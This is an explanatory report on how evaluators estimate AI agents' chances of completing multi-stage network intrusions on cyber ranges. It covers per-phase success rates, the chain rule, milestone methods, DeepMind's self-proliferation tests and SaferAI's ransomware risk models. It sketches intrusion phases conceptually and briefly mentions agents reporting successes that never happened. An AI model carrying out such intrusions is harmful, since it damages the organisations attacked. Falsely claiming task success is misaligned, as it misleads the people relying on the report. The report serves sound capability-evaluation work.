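# How errors compound in multi-stage AI intrusion attempts

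## Multi-stage intrusions and how AI agents are tested on them

An intrusion into a computer network is a series of actions by which someone without permission gets into an organisation's machines and reaches something valuable, such as customer records or control of a factory. The public can seldom reach the machine that holds the target directly, so an intruder usually has to get in through another machine and work towards it, and most later steps depend on earlier ones. AI systems can now do much of this work by themselves in simulated networks, and evaluators want to know how often a given system would complete the whole intrusion. They often estimate this by measuring the success rate on each part separately and multiplying the results.

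### One intrusion in five phases

Suppose an intruder wants the payroll records of a tile wholesaler that takes orders through a public website. The intruder gains first access by using a known, unrepaired fault in the website's software to take control of the web server. The server holds nothing of interest, so the intruder starts learning the network by checking which other machines respond and what each one does. This takes a while because most of what is there, such as printers and a stock database, is no help in reaching the records. On a shared drive, the intruder finds an old handover note containing an employee's password. This provides credentials, which are the names, passwords and keys used to identify legitimate users. The intruder uses the password to move to a computer in the accounts office. The payroll records are accessible from there, and copying them is the objective.

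The five phases depend on one another more than a list suggests. The password is useful only because the intruder already knew which machine would accept it. If the intruder overlooks the shared drive while exploring, nothing seems to go wrong until the next phase, when there is no password to find. A clumsy entry may set off an alarm that shuts the network hours later. There may also be a shortcut. If somebody left a copy of the payroll on the stock database, the intruder doesn't need a password.

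An intrusion can be divided into more or fewer than five phases. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods by purpose into "tactics". Four of these tactics, initial access, discovery, credential access and lateral movement (moving through the victim's network), match the first four phases of the wholesaler's case. The current edition has 15 tactics for business networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses four stages, because it models its workflow on authorised security testing: reconnaissance, exploitation of a public web application, everything the attacker does inside the network afterwards, and a final report. An evaluator who splits one phase into two gets two success rates instead of one, so per-phase success rates always depend on how the evaluator divides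 the intrusion.

### The agent and the range

Evaluators use "AI agent" to mean a language model together with software that lets it act. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) call this software "scaffolding" in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. The model receives its instructions and writes a command. The scaffolding runs the command on a machine and returns the output, which the model reads before writing the next command. A test may repeat this loop hundreds of times. The model sees the network only through these outputs, so misreading one early on can affect everything that follows. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that an agent's mistakes can propagate and compound like this. An agent's success rate describes the model and the scaffolding together because, as the same guide points out, a test of an agent tests both.

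Evaluators test agents on cyber ranges, which are isolated simulated networks built for testing attacks and defences, rather than on real companies. Some ranges are large and, like real networks, consist mostly of machines irrelevant to the attack. The eight ranges of Liu and colleagues contain 156 internal machines, of which 43 lie on an intended attack path and 113 are decoys. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated range construction and produced 1,148 ranges, each with three vulnerable machines that the agent must compromise in order because each one gives access to the next.

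Evaluators keep the trajectory of each test, the full record of the agent's actions and the system's responses. The UK's AI Security Institute calls this record a transcript and says it usually contains the task instruction, the agent's commentary, the commands it issued through its tools and the resulting outputs. The institute reads these transcripts, almost 6,400 in one analysis, because an average success rate doesn't show an agent's habits or how it fails.

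The trajectory alone does not show whether the agent succeeded, because an agent can report a success that never happened. In Anthropic's example, a travel agent announces that it has booked a flight, but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. Ranges therefore come with a separate checking program. Liu and colleagues have the agent leave a marker on each machine it takes over, and their checker looks for the markers. Their software also records how each run ended, such as by completion, timeout or an exhausted budget, which helps distinguish agent failures from equipment failures. Jiang and colleagues hide an objective on each vulnerable machine and log the round in which the agent first reached it, so an evaluator can see how far the agent got as well as whether it finished.

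### What a success rate counts

"The agent succeeds 60% of the time" can mean several things, depending on what the speaker counted. Research groups also use different words for the same thing, such as "attempt", "trial" and "rollout". Each term below has the same meaning throughout this report.

| Term | Meaning | In the wholesaler's network |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | A broad stage of an intrusion | Obtaining credentials |
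| Step | A smaller unit of work within a phase, which must succeed before the next can begin | Finding the handover note |
| Milestone | A checkable state that evaluators define in advance to mark progress | The agent holds a working password |
| Try | One effort at one step or milestone | One login with one password |
| Run | One complete evaluation, from the agent's starting position until it finishes, gives up or exhausts its budget | Everything from the first look at the website to the end of the test |

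An agent that fails five logins and gets in on the sixth has completed the login step, even though only 17% of its attempts succeeded. Treating that 17% as the success rate for the step greatly underestimates the agent.

Runs and milestones are just as easy to confuse. Jiang and colleagues gave the model Kimi-K3 one run on each of their 1,148 ranges, with the vulnerable services named in its instructions. It reached the first objective in 73.8% of runs, the first two in 64.2% and all three in 55.7%. The last figure is the complete-run success rate, the share of runs that reach the final objective. Average progress along the path was 64.6%. The "success rate" for the second machine could mean 64.2%, the share of all runs that got that far, or 87%, the share among runs that had already taken the first machine (64.2 divided by 73.8). The 87% is a conditional success rate, the chance that a step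 succeeds given that all earlier steps did. Average progress can also be much higher than the complete-run success rate. In a 32-step range that the AI Security Institute used, the model Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average but finished only three of ten runs, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

Even the complete-run rate depends on when a run is stopped and how refusals are counted. Jiang and colleagues stop a run after 300 rounds or one hour, and they count a refusal by the model as a failure. Liu and colleagues allow 500 actions and two hours inside the network, and they excluded 12 runs from their figures for one model because it had refused to go on. Both ways of treating refusals are defensible, but excluding them gives a better measure of what the model can do, as opposed to what it will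 do when asked.

Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so evaluators repeat runs and report two measures: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, which have to get things right every time. If an agent succeeds in 75% of its runs and the runs are independent, pass^3 is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, while pass@3 is 1 − 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 98%. For an intruder who can start again after each failure without being noticed, pass@k is the relevant measure.

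To estimate either measure from a batch of recorded runs, evaluators consider every possible group of k runs in the batch. The share of groups in which all runs succeeded estimates pass^k, and the share with at least one success estimates pass@k. If no run in the batch succeeded, both estimates and their estimated margins of error are zero, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that the true chance of success is not necessarily zero. Liu and colleagues use the label "Pass@3" for two different measures. Their "Pass@3 (Avg.)", 31.7% for GPT-5.5 in their networks, is the average success rate over three runs, while their "Pass@3 (Max)", 43.9%, is pass@3 in the usual sense.

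### Complete runs and prepared starts

The straightforward way to measure how often an agent completes an intrusion is to have it attempt the whole intrusion many times and count the successes. In each attempt, the agent starts outside the network and works through each phase on its own, and the effects of any luck or mistakes in one phase carry over to the next.

Alternatively, evaluators can test each phase separately by starting the agent at a milestone as if it had completed everything before it. In the wholesaler's network, they might give it control of the web server, an accurate map of the other machines and the working password, then see whether it reaches the accounts office. Højmark and colleagues describe two ways to prepare such a start. A person can write a correct solution to the earlier part, which gives the agent a tidy state to continue from. Or the evaluators can pick at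 random from trajectories in which an agent reached the milestone on its own, in which case the state includes whatever that agent left behind.

Even with a prepared start, the agent works within a particular intrusion, whereas much security testing of AI relies on free-standing exercises. In a "capture the flag" challenge, for example, the agent solves a single security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text, with no wider network around it. The AI Security Institute, in remarks reported by The Decoder, said such challenges test skills in isolation, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. *CyScenarioBench*, a private set of tests from the AI security company Irregular, covers single tasks, longer paths made of several tasks, and whole campaigns with more than one possible route. Irregular built the longer tests because models often do well on individual tasks but fail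 to put them in sequence or repair the results of their own errors.

Complete runs are the most direct test, but evaluators also study the phases, mainly because complete successes may be too rare to count. Højmark and colleagues point out that when an agent completes an intrusion with probability P, evaluators need 1/P runs on average to see one success. If the chance is one in a thousand, that means a thousand runs. GPT-5.5 took 85 minutes on average in the networks of Liu and colleagues, even though those tests covered only the work inside the network. A thousand runs of that length would take 59 days of machine time. Running many copies of the range in parallel would shorten the wait but not lower the cost, and the runs would probably yield a handful of successes at best, too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Runs also take longer in more realistic networks. When Jiang and colleagues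 raised the number of visible machines from about 7 to about 50, Kimi-K3's median run time rose from 33 minutes to 57.

Testing each phase separately takes far fewer runs than testing the whole intrusion. An agent that succeeds at each of five phases one time in four will complete all five in about one run in a thousand, but an evaluator who starts it at each phase in turn will see a success at each after about four tries on average. The results also show where the agent gets stuck. Testing by phase matters for dangerous abilities because even a small chance of success may be unacceptable, and a modest drop in the agent's error rate can produce a large jump in completed runs. However, someone has to do the work of building a starting point for each phase, and the agent may still fail from all of them. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies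 such records with no successes and finds that their meaning for a long series of attempts depends heavily on how much progress each failure wipes out.

The saving is also useful only if results on separate phases predict how an agent performs on a full intrusion, and the evidence on this is mixed. Irregular's experience suggests that testing phases separately overestimates an agent because it misses the agent's difficulty in combining them. Højmark and colleagues found the opposite on general multi-step tasks, none of them intrusions. Their predictions from milestones were usually lower than the agents' actual completion rates, which they attributed to successful routes that the milestones left out. Evaluators may also place an agent in states that differ from those it would reach by itself, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not test for this. An estimate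 that is too low may lead evaluators to treat a dangerous system as harmless, while one that is too high may lead to restrictions on a useful system or direct defenders to the wrong threat. Evaluators therefore need to know when multiplying phase results gives an accurate estimate and, when it does not, whether the estimate is too high or too low.

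## Multiplying success rates across phases

Multiplying the success rates of each phase gives the exact overall success rate if each one is conditional on success in all earlier phases. Evaluators often lack conditional rates and multiply the ones they have, which assumes that the agent would succeed at the same rates after completing the earlier phases.

### The chain rule and independence

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. It completes the first step in 60 of them and goes on to complete the second in 45 of those 60. It has completed both steps in 45% of its runs, which is 60% times 75%. If P(s2 | s1) stands for the chance of succeeding at the second step given success at the first, then P(s1 and s2) = P(s1) × P(s2 | s1). To add a third step, treat the first two as a single event and multiply by the chance of the third given both. Continuing in this way up to step n gives the chain rule:

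P(all succeed) = P(s1) × P(s2 | s1) × P(s3 | s1, s2) × … × P(sn | s1, …, sn−1)

The chain rule holds however strongly the steps depend on one another, because the conditional rates already include the dependence. The independence assumption is much stronger. It replaces each conditional rate, such as P(s2 | s1), with an unconditional one, such as P(s2), which is correct only if success at earlier steps doesn't affect later ones. In the tile wholesaler's network, it does. For example, an agent that found the password by reading everything on the shared drive has probably also learned which computers the accounts staff use.

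If an agent has a conditional success rate of 0.90 at each of ten steps, its chance of completing all ten is 0.90^10, or 35%. At 0.95 the chance is 60%, and at 0.99 it is 90%. Small differences in reliability therefore matter a great deal over a long task. The chance of having completed every step so far drops below one half at the 7th step for an agent at 0.90, the 14th at 0.95 and the 69th at 0.99.

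If the ten rates come from ten separate tests, they don't determine how often the agent completes all ten steps. For example, an agent might try every step in every run, even after a failure, and fail each step in 10% of runs. If no two failures occur in the same run, every run contains one failure and the agent completes none. It completes 90% if the failures all occur in the same runs, and about 35% if they are independent.

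| Success rate at each of ten steps | Complete runs if failures never coincide | If steps are independent | If failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 90% | 99% |

Assuming that phases succeed or fail independently matters less for a very reliable agent. With a 0.99 success rate in each of ten phases, the highest and lowest possible overall success rates are only nine percentage points apart. For a less reliable agent, the assumption can affect the result more than anything the evaluators measured. If failures tend to coincide, for instance because some targets are harder at every phase, the true overall success rate is higher than multiplying the phase rates would give.

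### When the product predicts something

When all the phase success rates come from complete runs, multiplying them gives back the complete-run success rate. In Jiang and colleagues' runs of Kimi-K3, the model took the first machine in about 847 of 1,148 runs, the first two in 737 and all three in 639. The conditional rates are 847/1,148, 737/847 and 639/737. In their product, 847 and 737 cancel, leaving 639/1,148, or 55.7%, which is the complete-run success rate the researchers had already counted. The calculation can show where runs fail (here 26% failed at the first machine, and about 13% of the runs that reached each later machine failed there), but it can't predict the complete-run rate, because that rate is already part of the calculation.

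Multiplying the shares of all runs (73.8%, 64.2% and 55.7%) gives 26%, less than half the true rate. The later shares already include every failure at the first machine, so multiplying them counts those failures again.

The product predicts something new only when the rates come from outside the full runs, such as from runs started partway through from a prepared state, standalone exercises or expert judgement. Multiplying these rates assumes that each one equals the agent's success rate at that phase of a real run, given that it completed the earlier phases. Besides independence between steps, this requires equally difficult targets in both settings and a comparable budget of time and tries.

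### Dividing the work more finely

Each factor below 1 makes a product smaller, so an evaluator can lower a prediction just by listing more steps. The ten-step intrusion with a success rate of 0.90 at each step has a predicted overall success rate of 35%. If an evaluator splits every step in two and keeps 0.90 for all twenty, the prediction falls to 12%, although nothing about the agent or the network has changed. To keep the prediction at 35%, the conditional rates of each pair of half-steps have to multiply to 0.90, as they would if each were about 0.949.

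Rates counted in the same set of runs meet this requirement automatically. A "typical" rate per step can mislead when someone applies it to a different description of the work. In the AI Security Institute's 32-step range, Claude Mythos Preview finished three of ten runs, equivalent to a constant rate of 0.963 per step. If the institute had divided the same range into 16 steps, the same result would give 0.928 per step, and 64 steps would give 0.981. Someone who applied 0.963 to the 16-step version would predict that the model finishes 55% of its runs instead of 30%.

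Dividing an attack into finer steps has advantages, especially when the success rates come from people's judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, decides when to stop dividing. Experts find narrow questions easier to answer than broad ones, and narrow steps are easier to match with benchmarks, which usually test narrow skills. A detailed model also shows which step holds attackers back.

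Splitting an attack into a series of specific actions makes the estimate less accurate. An expert who estimates how often a state-backed group gets into a network can draw on the overall record, including methods that nobody has listed. With a fixed list of steps, an attack that succeeds by an unlisted route counts as a failure. Experts may also imagine different methods when they answer the separate questions, so that the combined answers describe an attack that could not happen. Murray and colleagues therefore leave out steps that are helpful but not necessary, as well as steps whose failure is already counted in another step. They also don't divide a step if data exist on how often it succeeds but not on how attackers carry it out.

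### How uncertainty compounds

Evaluators estimate each rate from a limited number of tries, and the errors in these estimates build up in the product. *An allocation scheme for estimating the reliability of a parallel-series system* (2012), a paper from reliability engineering, gives the formula for rates estimated in separate tests. Let R be the true product and Rj the true rate at step j, with a hat marking an estimate:

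Var(R̂) / R² = (1 + Var(R̂1) / R1²) × … × (1 + Var(R̂n) / Rn²) − 1

Each fraction is a relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. When these fractions are small, their sum is approximately the relative variance of the product. If a true rate of 0.90 is estimated from ten tries, the standard error is about 0.095, roughly a tenth of the rate. The standard error for the product of ten such rates is about a third of the product, so the evaluator's estimate would be 35% give or take 12 percentage points. With 100 tries at each step, the standard error falls to about 4 points.

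More tries reduce random errors, which partly cancel across steps, but they do not reduce a bias that affects every step, and that bias compounds. If the test conditions raise the measured success rate of each of ten steps from 0.90 to 0.945, an overestimate of 5%, the predicted rate for complete runs is 57% instead of 35%.

Multiplying the lower confidence bounds for each step can give a misleadingly low estimate of an agent's chance of completing them all. If an agent succeeds at a step in ten tries out of ten, its true success rate may still be below 1, so evaluators report a one-sided 95% lower bound, the rate at which ten successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving p¹⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.74. If the agent has the same perfect record at each of ten steps, multiplying the ten lower bounds gives 0.05. An evaluator who reported this figure would be saying that the agent might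 complete only one run in twenty, even though it succeeded in all 100 tries.

This bound is very cautious because it assumes that every step has its lowest plausible success rate at once. If all ten true rates were 0.74, the chance of 100 successes in 100 tests would be about one in ten trillion. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) calculates a bound for the whole system from all the test results together. When every test succeeds and the least-tested part has m tests, the lower bound for the whole system is α^(1/m), where α is the accepted chance of error. With ten tests per step and α = 0.05, the lower bound for the complete ten-step sequence is 0.74, the same as for a single step.

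If the ten true rates multiply to R, the chance of succeeding in all 100 tries is R¹⁰, which is below 5% whenever R is below 0.74. Succeeding in all 100 tries is equivalent to succeeding in ten imaginary complete runs, where the first run consists of the first try at each step, the second run consists of the second tries, and so on.

Multiplying separate 95% bounds also doesn't by itself guarantee 95% confidence in the product. If each bound is right 95% of the time and the tests are independent, the chance that all ten are right may be as low as 60%. The standard fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted chance of error among the steps. Each step then needs a 99.5% bound, and the product drops to 0.005. In Li's example, one component passes all six of its tests and another passes all eight. The joint lower bound at 90% confidence is 0.68, compared with 0.51 from multiplying the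 separate bounds and 0.42 with the correction. When the components pass only four of six and seven of eight tests, the three figures are 0.32, 0.20 and 0.14. All of these bounds account only for sampling error, not for any difference between success rates in separate tests and in a complete intrusion.

### SaferAI's nine models

In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, advises companies to set out the sequence of steps an attacker must take and to state the assumptions behind it. GovAI, a research organisation, notes in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that few published models explain how AI's cyber abilities might lead to harm. SaferAI published one detailed set in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models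 nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The attackers are people who use AI, not agents working alone, but the calculation is the same as for an agent's phases.

For each kind of attack, the authors multiply the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They build the chance of success from the tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which had 14 at the time, and keep only those whose failure would end the attack. In their model of ransomware against a small company, they leave out "persistence", the effort to keep access over a long period, because a fast attacker may not need it. They also drop "defense evasion" as a separate tactic because the rates for the other tactics already reflect whether the attacker escapes notice. They treat the preparations before the attack as certain to succeed.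 Nine tactics remain, with these estimates for attackers who get no help from AI:

| Tactic | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Execution (running the attacker's code) | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Discovery | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Lateral movement | 50% | 65% | 80% |
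| Collection (gathering data to steal) | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Command and control (staying in contact with captured machines) | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Exfiltration (sending the data out) | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Impact (encrypting the victim's files) | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Product | 0.1% | 6.4% | 43% |

The 6.4% figure comes from the paper. The other two products only show the range between the extremes, since nobody expects all nine rates to be at their lowest or highest together. Each of the last six tactics looks easy on its own, but 70% of the attackers who have already gained administrator rights fail at one of them. An expert asked directly about that 70% figure might or might not agree with it.

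The paper writes the chance of success with the full chain rule, then conditions each tactic only on the one before it and on B, the AI system's benchmark score, so that each factor becomes P(si | si−1, B). This shortcut is exact if a tactic can succeed only after all the earlier ones have, because success at the previous tactic then implies success at all those before it. The paper argues instead that the shortcut gives the same answer because an attack with any failed tactic fails, which isn't quite sufficient. The paper allows the order in the calculation to differ from the order in the attack, and then success at one tactic need not imply success at all those listed before it. In that case, the product can be too high or too low.

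The score B is the hardest task the AI system can complete on one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities that the system must detect, exploit or repair. Conditioning on B accounts for some of the dependence between tactics, because a system that helps a lot with one tactic will probably help with others. It can't account for dependence that comes from the victim, since a company that is slow to repair its software may also be slow to notice an intruder, whatever AI the attacker uses.

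Some tactics include several techniques, and the model combines their success rates in three ways. Suppose one technique works 50% of the time and another 40%. If the attacker needs both, an AND node multiplies the rates and gives 20%. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, an OR node gives 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%. A CHOICE node covers attackers who must commit to one technique, for example because a failure would expose them. An attacker who picks each technique half the time would succeed 45% of the time. The AND and OR figures assume that the techniques succeed independently. The model also omits the "leak" term that such models normally include for unlisted routes, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper that they haven't found every path to success.

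### Where the numbers came from

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part. For each factor, the experts considered five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated what the factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could do that task and all the easier ones. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They answered again after an online discussion. The ransomware model, which covers a single kind of attack, has ten factors and so required 50 sets of estimates per expert. The process cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to SaferAI's later post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*.

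The estimates for the other eight models came from simulated experts, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. On the ransomware model, where the two groups could be compared, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, perhaps only because the five personas were too alike. Their answers are therefore a weak guide to how uncertain the estimates are.

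The study combines the estimates by fitting a probability distribution to each expert's answers and using Monte Carlo sampling, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each round picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Using one expert per round preserves some of the dependence between estimates, because an expert who is pessimistic about one tactic may be pessimistic about the rest.

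Uncertainty grows along the chain. For attackers with the best AI of late 2025, the middle 90% of the simulated experts' values for execution ran from 10% to 92%, a ninefold range and the widest of any tactic. For the whole attack, it ran from 0.4% to 15%, a range of about 34 times. The most likely values for the nine tactics multiply to 11%, or just under 4% if the extortion must also succeed, but the most likely value for the whole attack was 1.6%. The figures differ because several of the distributions have long tails towards low values, and the most likely value of a product is generally not the product of the most likely values. The 1.6% isn't comparable with the 6.4% for attackers without AI, which was calculated by simple multiplication, so the lower figure doesn't show that AI made attackers worse.

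### The authors' simplifications and their defence

An attacker may move between machines several times, but the models have only one lateral-movement factor. Murray and colleagues asked experts for a single joint probability covering every use of a tactic in the attack. They recognise that later uses may be easier, because a method that worked once may work again. For instance, if the first of three moves succeeds 80% of the time and each later one 95%, the joint probability is 72%. An expert who treated all three moves like the first would say 51%, and one who thought only of the first move would say 80%. Murray and colleagues say they traded accuracy for a simpler question, but admit that the expert must still imagine all the uses and combine them mentally.

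The models also treat each tactic as either a success or a failure. A real attacker may map only half the network, or get in but leave traces that help defenders later, and the models omit any effect such partial results have on the next tactic. They also leave out tactics that improve the odds without being essential. The authors argue that these simplifications keep the models tractable and reduce the number of factors to estimate, which also lowers the risk of fitting a complicated model to very little data. They rejected a detailed tree of routes through a typical network for similar reasons. No single network represents all victims, data on specific networks are sparse, and the experts might have had too many questions to answer.

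In the later post, SaferAI says its most notable statistical assumption is that the factors are independent. The experts' success rates for tactics are still conditional on earlier success, but within one expert's estimates at a given benchmark score, the simulation draws each factor's value separately. For example, it draws the number of attackers separately from the chance of success, although more criminals would presumably attempt an attack that succeeds more often. If an expert has misjudged several tactics in the same direction, say by overrating companies' defences throughout, the true uncertainty is wider than the simulated range. SaferAI could have linked the distributions using copulas, but decided against it because the experts would also have had to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might do more harm than good.

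SaferAI hasn't yet tested the models against data on real incidents. It did check that its ransomware model implies plausible criminal incomes and a plausible share of worldwide ransom payments, but this is weak support for the 6.4% because two of the three figures behind its estimate of yearly attempts already assumed a success rate of about 10%. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions and thinks the models are more useful for comparing risks and for showing experts where they disagree.

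A commenter on the post doubted that the detailed approach was worth it and suggested asking experts directly for the total yearly damage. In his view, agreement on narrow questions may hide the larger uncertainty about how to combine the answers, and a rigid model can leave out factors that would change the total, such as defenders spending more as losses mount. The authors answered that experts found narrow questions easier and that broad ones leave each expert imagining a different attack. They also cited older research in which breaking a question down improved people's estimates, but conceded that combining the parts might lose whatever accuracy the narrow questions gain. They would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to correct the multiplied estimate, but so far they have lacked the time and money.

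## Testing each phase from a prepared start

SaferAI asked people how often attackers get through each tactic, but an evaluator with a working agent and a cyber range can measure it. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) describes a way to do this, a milestone method that estimates how often an agent would finish a task it almost never finishes in practice.

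### The milestone method

The evaluators choose milestones that they expect every successful run to pass in the same order. For each milestone, they build a prepared start from a human-written solution to the earlier part, give the agent several tries from there, and record the share that succeed. They multiply these shares to estimate the success rate of a complete run. As in SaferAI's models, each share is conditional only on the milestone just before it.

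Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each one time in twenty, so it finishes one run in 400. Of 100 complete runs, about 95 will fail at the first milestone and give no data on the second, and there is a 78% chance that none will finish. If the evaluator instead runs 100 tries at each milestone, starting the second set from a prepared state, they can expect about five successes at each. Multiplying the two measured success rates then gives an estimate with a standard error of about 65% of the true rate, compared with 200% for the complete runs. The two methods use similar resources if failed runs use up their whole budget, because each separate try covers only half the task.

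Højmark and colleagues prove that N tries at every milestone never give a noisier estimate than N complete runs. To see why, let x stand for 1/p − 1 at each milestone, where p is the agent's success rate there. The relative variances of the two estimates are:

Milestones: (1 + x1/N) × … × (1 + xn/N) − 1

Complete runs: [(1 + x1) × … × (1 + xn) − 1] / N

Multiplying out the brackets gives the same terms in both formulas, but the milestone formula divides a term with two x's by N² and one with three by N³, while the complete-run formula divides every term by N. The saving is greatest when success rates are low, because the x's are then large.

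### Forty failures and a bound of 1 in 2,700

"Implement paper", one of the DeepMind tasks testing self-proliferation (an agent's ability to spread and sustain itself without human help), had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided tries at every milestone. Multiplying the observed rates gives an estimated success rate of zero for the whole task, but an agent that succeeds at a milestone 5% of the time would still fail all ten tries about 60% of the time.

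Phuong and colleagues therefore calculated an upper bound. They first assumed that every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely at each milestone, independently of the others. After ten failures at a given milestone, there is then a 97.5% probability that its success rate is below 28%. Four rates of 28% multiply to about 1 in 150, but multiplying separate limits again gives too high a bound. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed the record and found that the 97.5% limit for the product itself is below 1 in 2,700.

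An evaluator using complete runs and the same kind of starting assumption would need nearly 10,000 runs without a success to get the same bound. Forty short tests can replace them only because the method assumes the agent has to pass all four milestones. If the agent could skip three of them, the tests would support only the 28% limit for the fourth.

The bound also depends on the statistical method. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues instead use the highest success rate at which forty failures would still occur 2.5% of the time. That rate is 8.8% at each milestone, and multiplying the rates for all four milestones gives a limit of about 1 in 16,600. Both limits apply to a single complete run, not to a long series of attempts.

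### Comparing the product with complete runs

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks that agents could finish often enough for successes to be counted. The tasks involved programming, logic and arithmetic, such as following puzzles through a series of folders or calculating volumes of freon. The paper describes them as mainly from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, but its appendix marks only four as adapted from GAIA. GPT-4o attempted six tasks and GPT-3.5 the other four.

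Each task had 100 complete runs and 100 tries per milestone. Tries at later milestones continued from randomly chosen trajectories in which the agent had passed the previous milestone, rather than from human-written solutions, and the agent had only what was left of its 30-message allowance. The researchers then graded the same complete runs under both a strict rule, which required the agent to submit the correct value for every milestone in order, and a lenient rule, which counted only the final answer.

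| Task | Product of milestone rates | Upper limit of the estimate | Complete runs, order enforced | Complete runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Debugging program | 36% | 45% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace | 18% | 23% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 67% | 75% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 32% | 40% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39% | 48% | 46% | 79% |
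| Food sales | 77% | 84% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 25% | 33% | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 56% | 65% | 58% | 91% |
| Double then double | 95% | 97% | 96% | 96% |

With the order enforced, the product of the phase success rates predicted the success rates of complete runs well. Only the agent-script task fell outside the predicted 97.5% interval, and its "true" rate of 1% came from a single success in 100 runs. If the real rate were 0.3%, the top of the interval, about a quarter of 100-run batches would contain at least one success.

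When only the final answer counted, the product was too low on all ten tasks, and on seven of them the true rate was above the interval. The Collatz and marathon rates were above it by less than two percentage points, which could easily be chance, but the scavenger hunt and freon rates were above it by 31 and 26 points. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old models and these were general tasks, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about current agents in a network.

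The two gradings differ because agents sometimes got the right answer without submitting every milestone correctly. This happened in 33 runs of the scavenger hunt and 33 of the freon task. Agents sometimes took an unexpected approach; one worked in marathons per hour instead of kilometres per hour. They also guessed intermediate results or forgot to submit them, so part of the underestimate comes from how the milestones were graded. The later tries began from the agent's own work, so unrealistically tidy starts can't explain the underestimate.

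Phuong and colleagues used a second method for milestones that an agent never passed. The model proposes several next actions, ranked by the probability the model assigns them, highest first, and an expert takes the first useful one. Taking the action in position i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The estimate therefore halves at every step even if the model's first choice is always right, and after ten steps it is below 1 in 1,000. In Højmark and colleagues' test, this method estimated a 0.4% success rate for the simple doubling task, which the agent completed 96% of the time.

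### Routes that the milestones leave out

An intruder often has more ways to reach its goal than an agent solving an arithmetic problem. In the wholesaler's network, an agent that finds a copy of the payroll on the stock database gets the records without reaching the milestone of holding a working password. If it finds the copy in 15% of runs and completes the planned route in 10% of the other runs, its complete-run success rate is 23.5%, but the milestone method would give 10%.

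Grading against a fixed solution may have a similar effect. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divided authorised attacks on 12 vulnerable web systems into stages and compared the models' work at each stage with experts' answers. Nine models, now old, averaged about 0.25 both at choosing the next attack and at writing it. The product of those two scores is about 6%, but an automated version of PentestGPT, a tool built on such models, completed 31% of its end-to-end tests. Multiplying stage scores to estimate end-to-end success is misleading because the scores measure agreement with experts, not the chance of success, and a complete system can revise an attack that fails.

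Evaluators can reduce the problem by choosing only milestones that every route must pass through, or by using a range without a planned route and scoring only the objective. The first option leaves fewer milestones, so it saves fewer runs.

### Starts that are cleaner than the agent's own

A person who prepares a start usually gives the agent an accurate map, the right password and machines in good order. An agent that reached the same point by itself may have mapped half the network, written down the wrong owner for the password and left a service broken. *Hackers or Hallucinators? (2026)*, a survey of AI systems for authorised attack testing, criticises manually prepared states as idealised and points out that testing stages separately cuts off the flow of information between them. This break usually helps the agent by removing its earlier misunderstandings, but it also removes useful details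 the agent would have picked up on the way.

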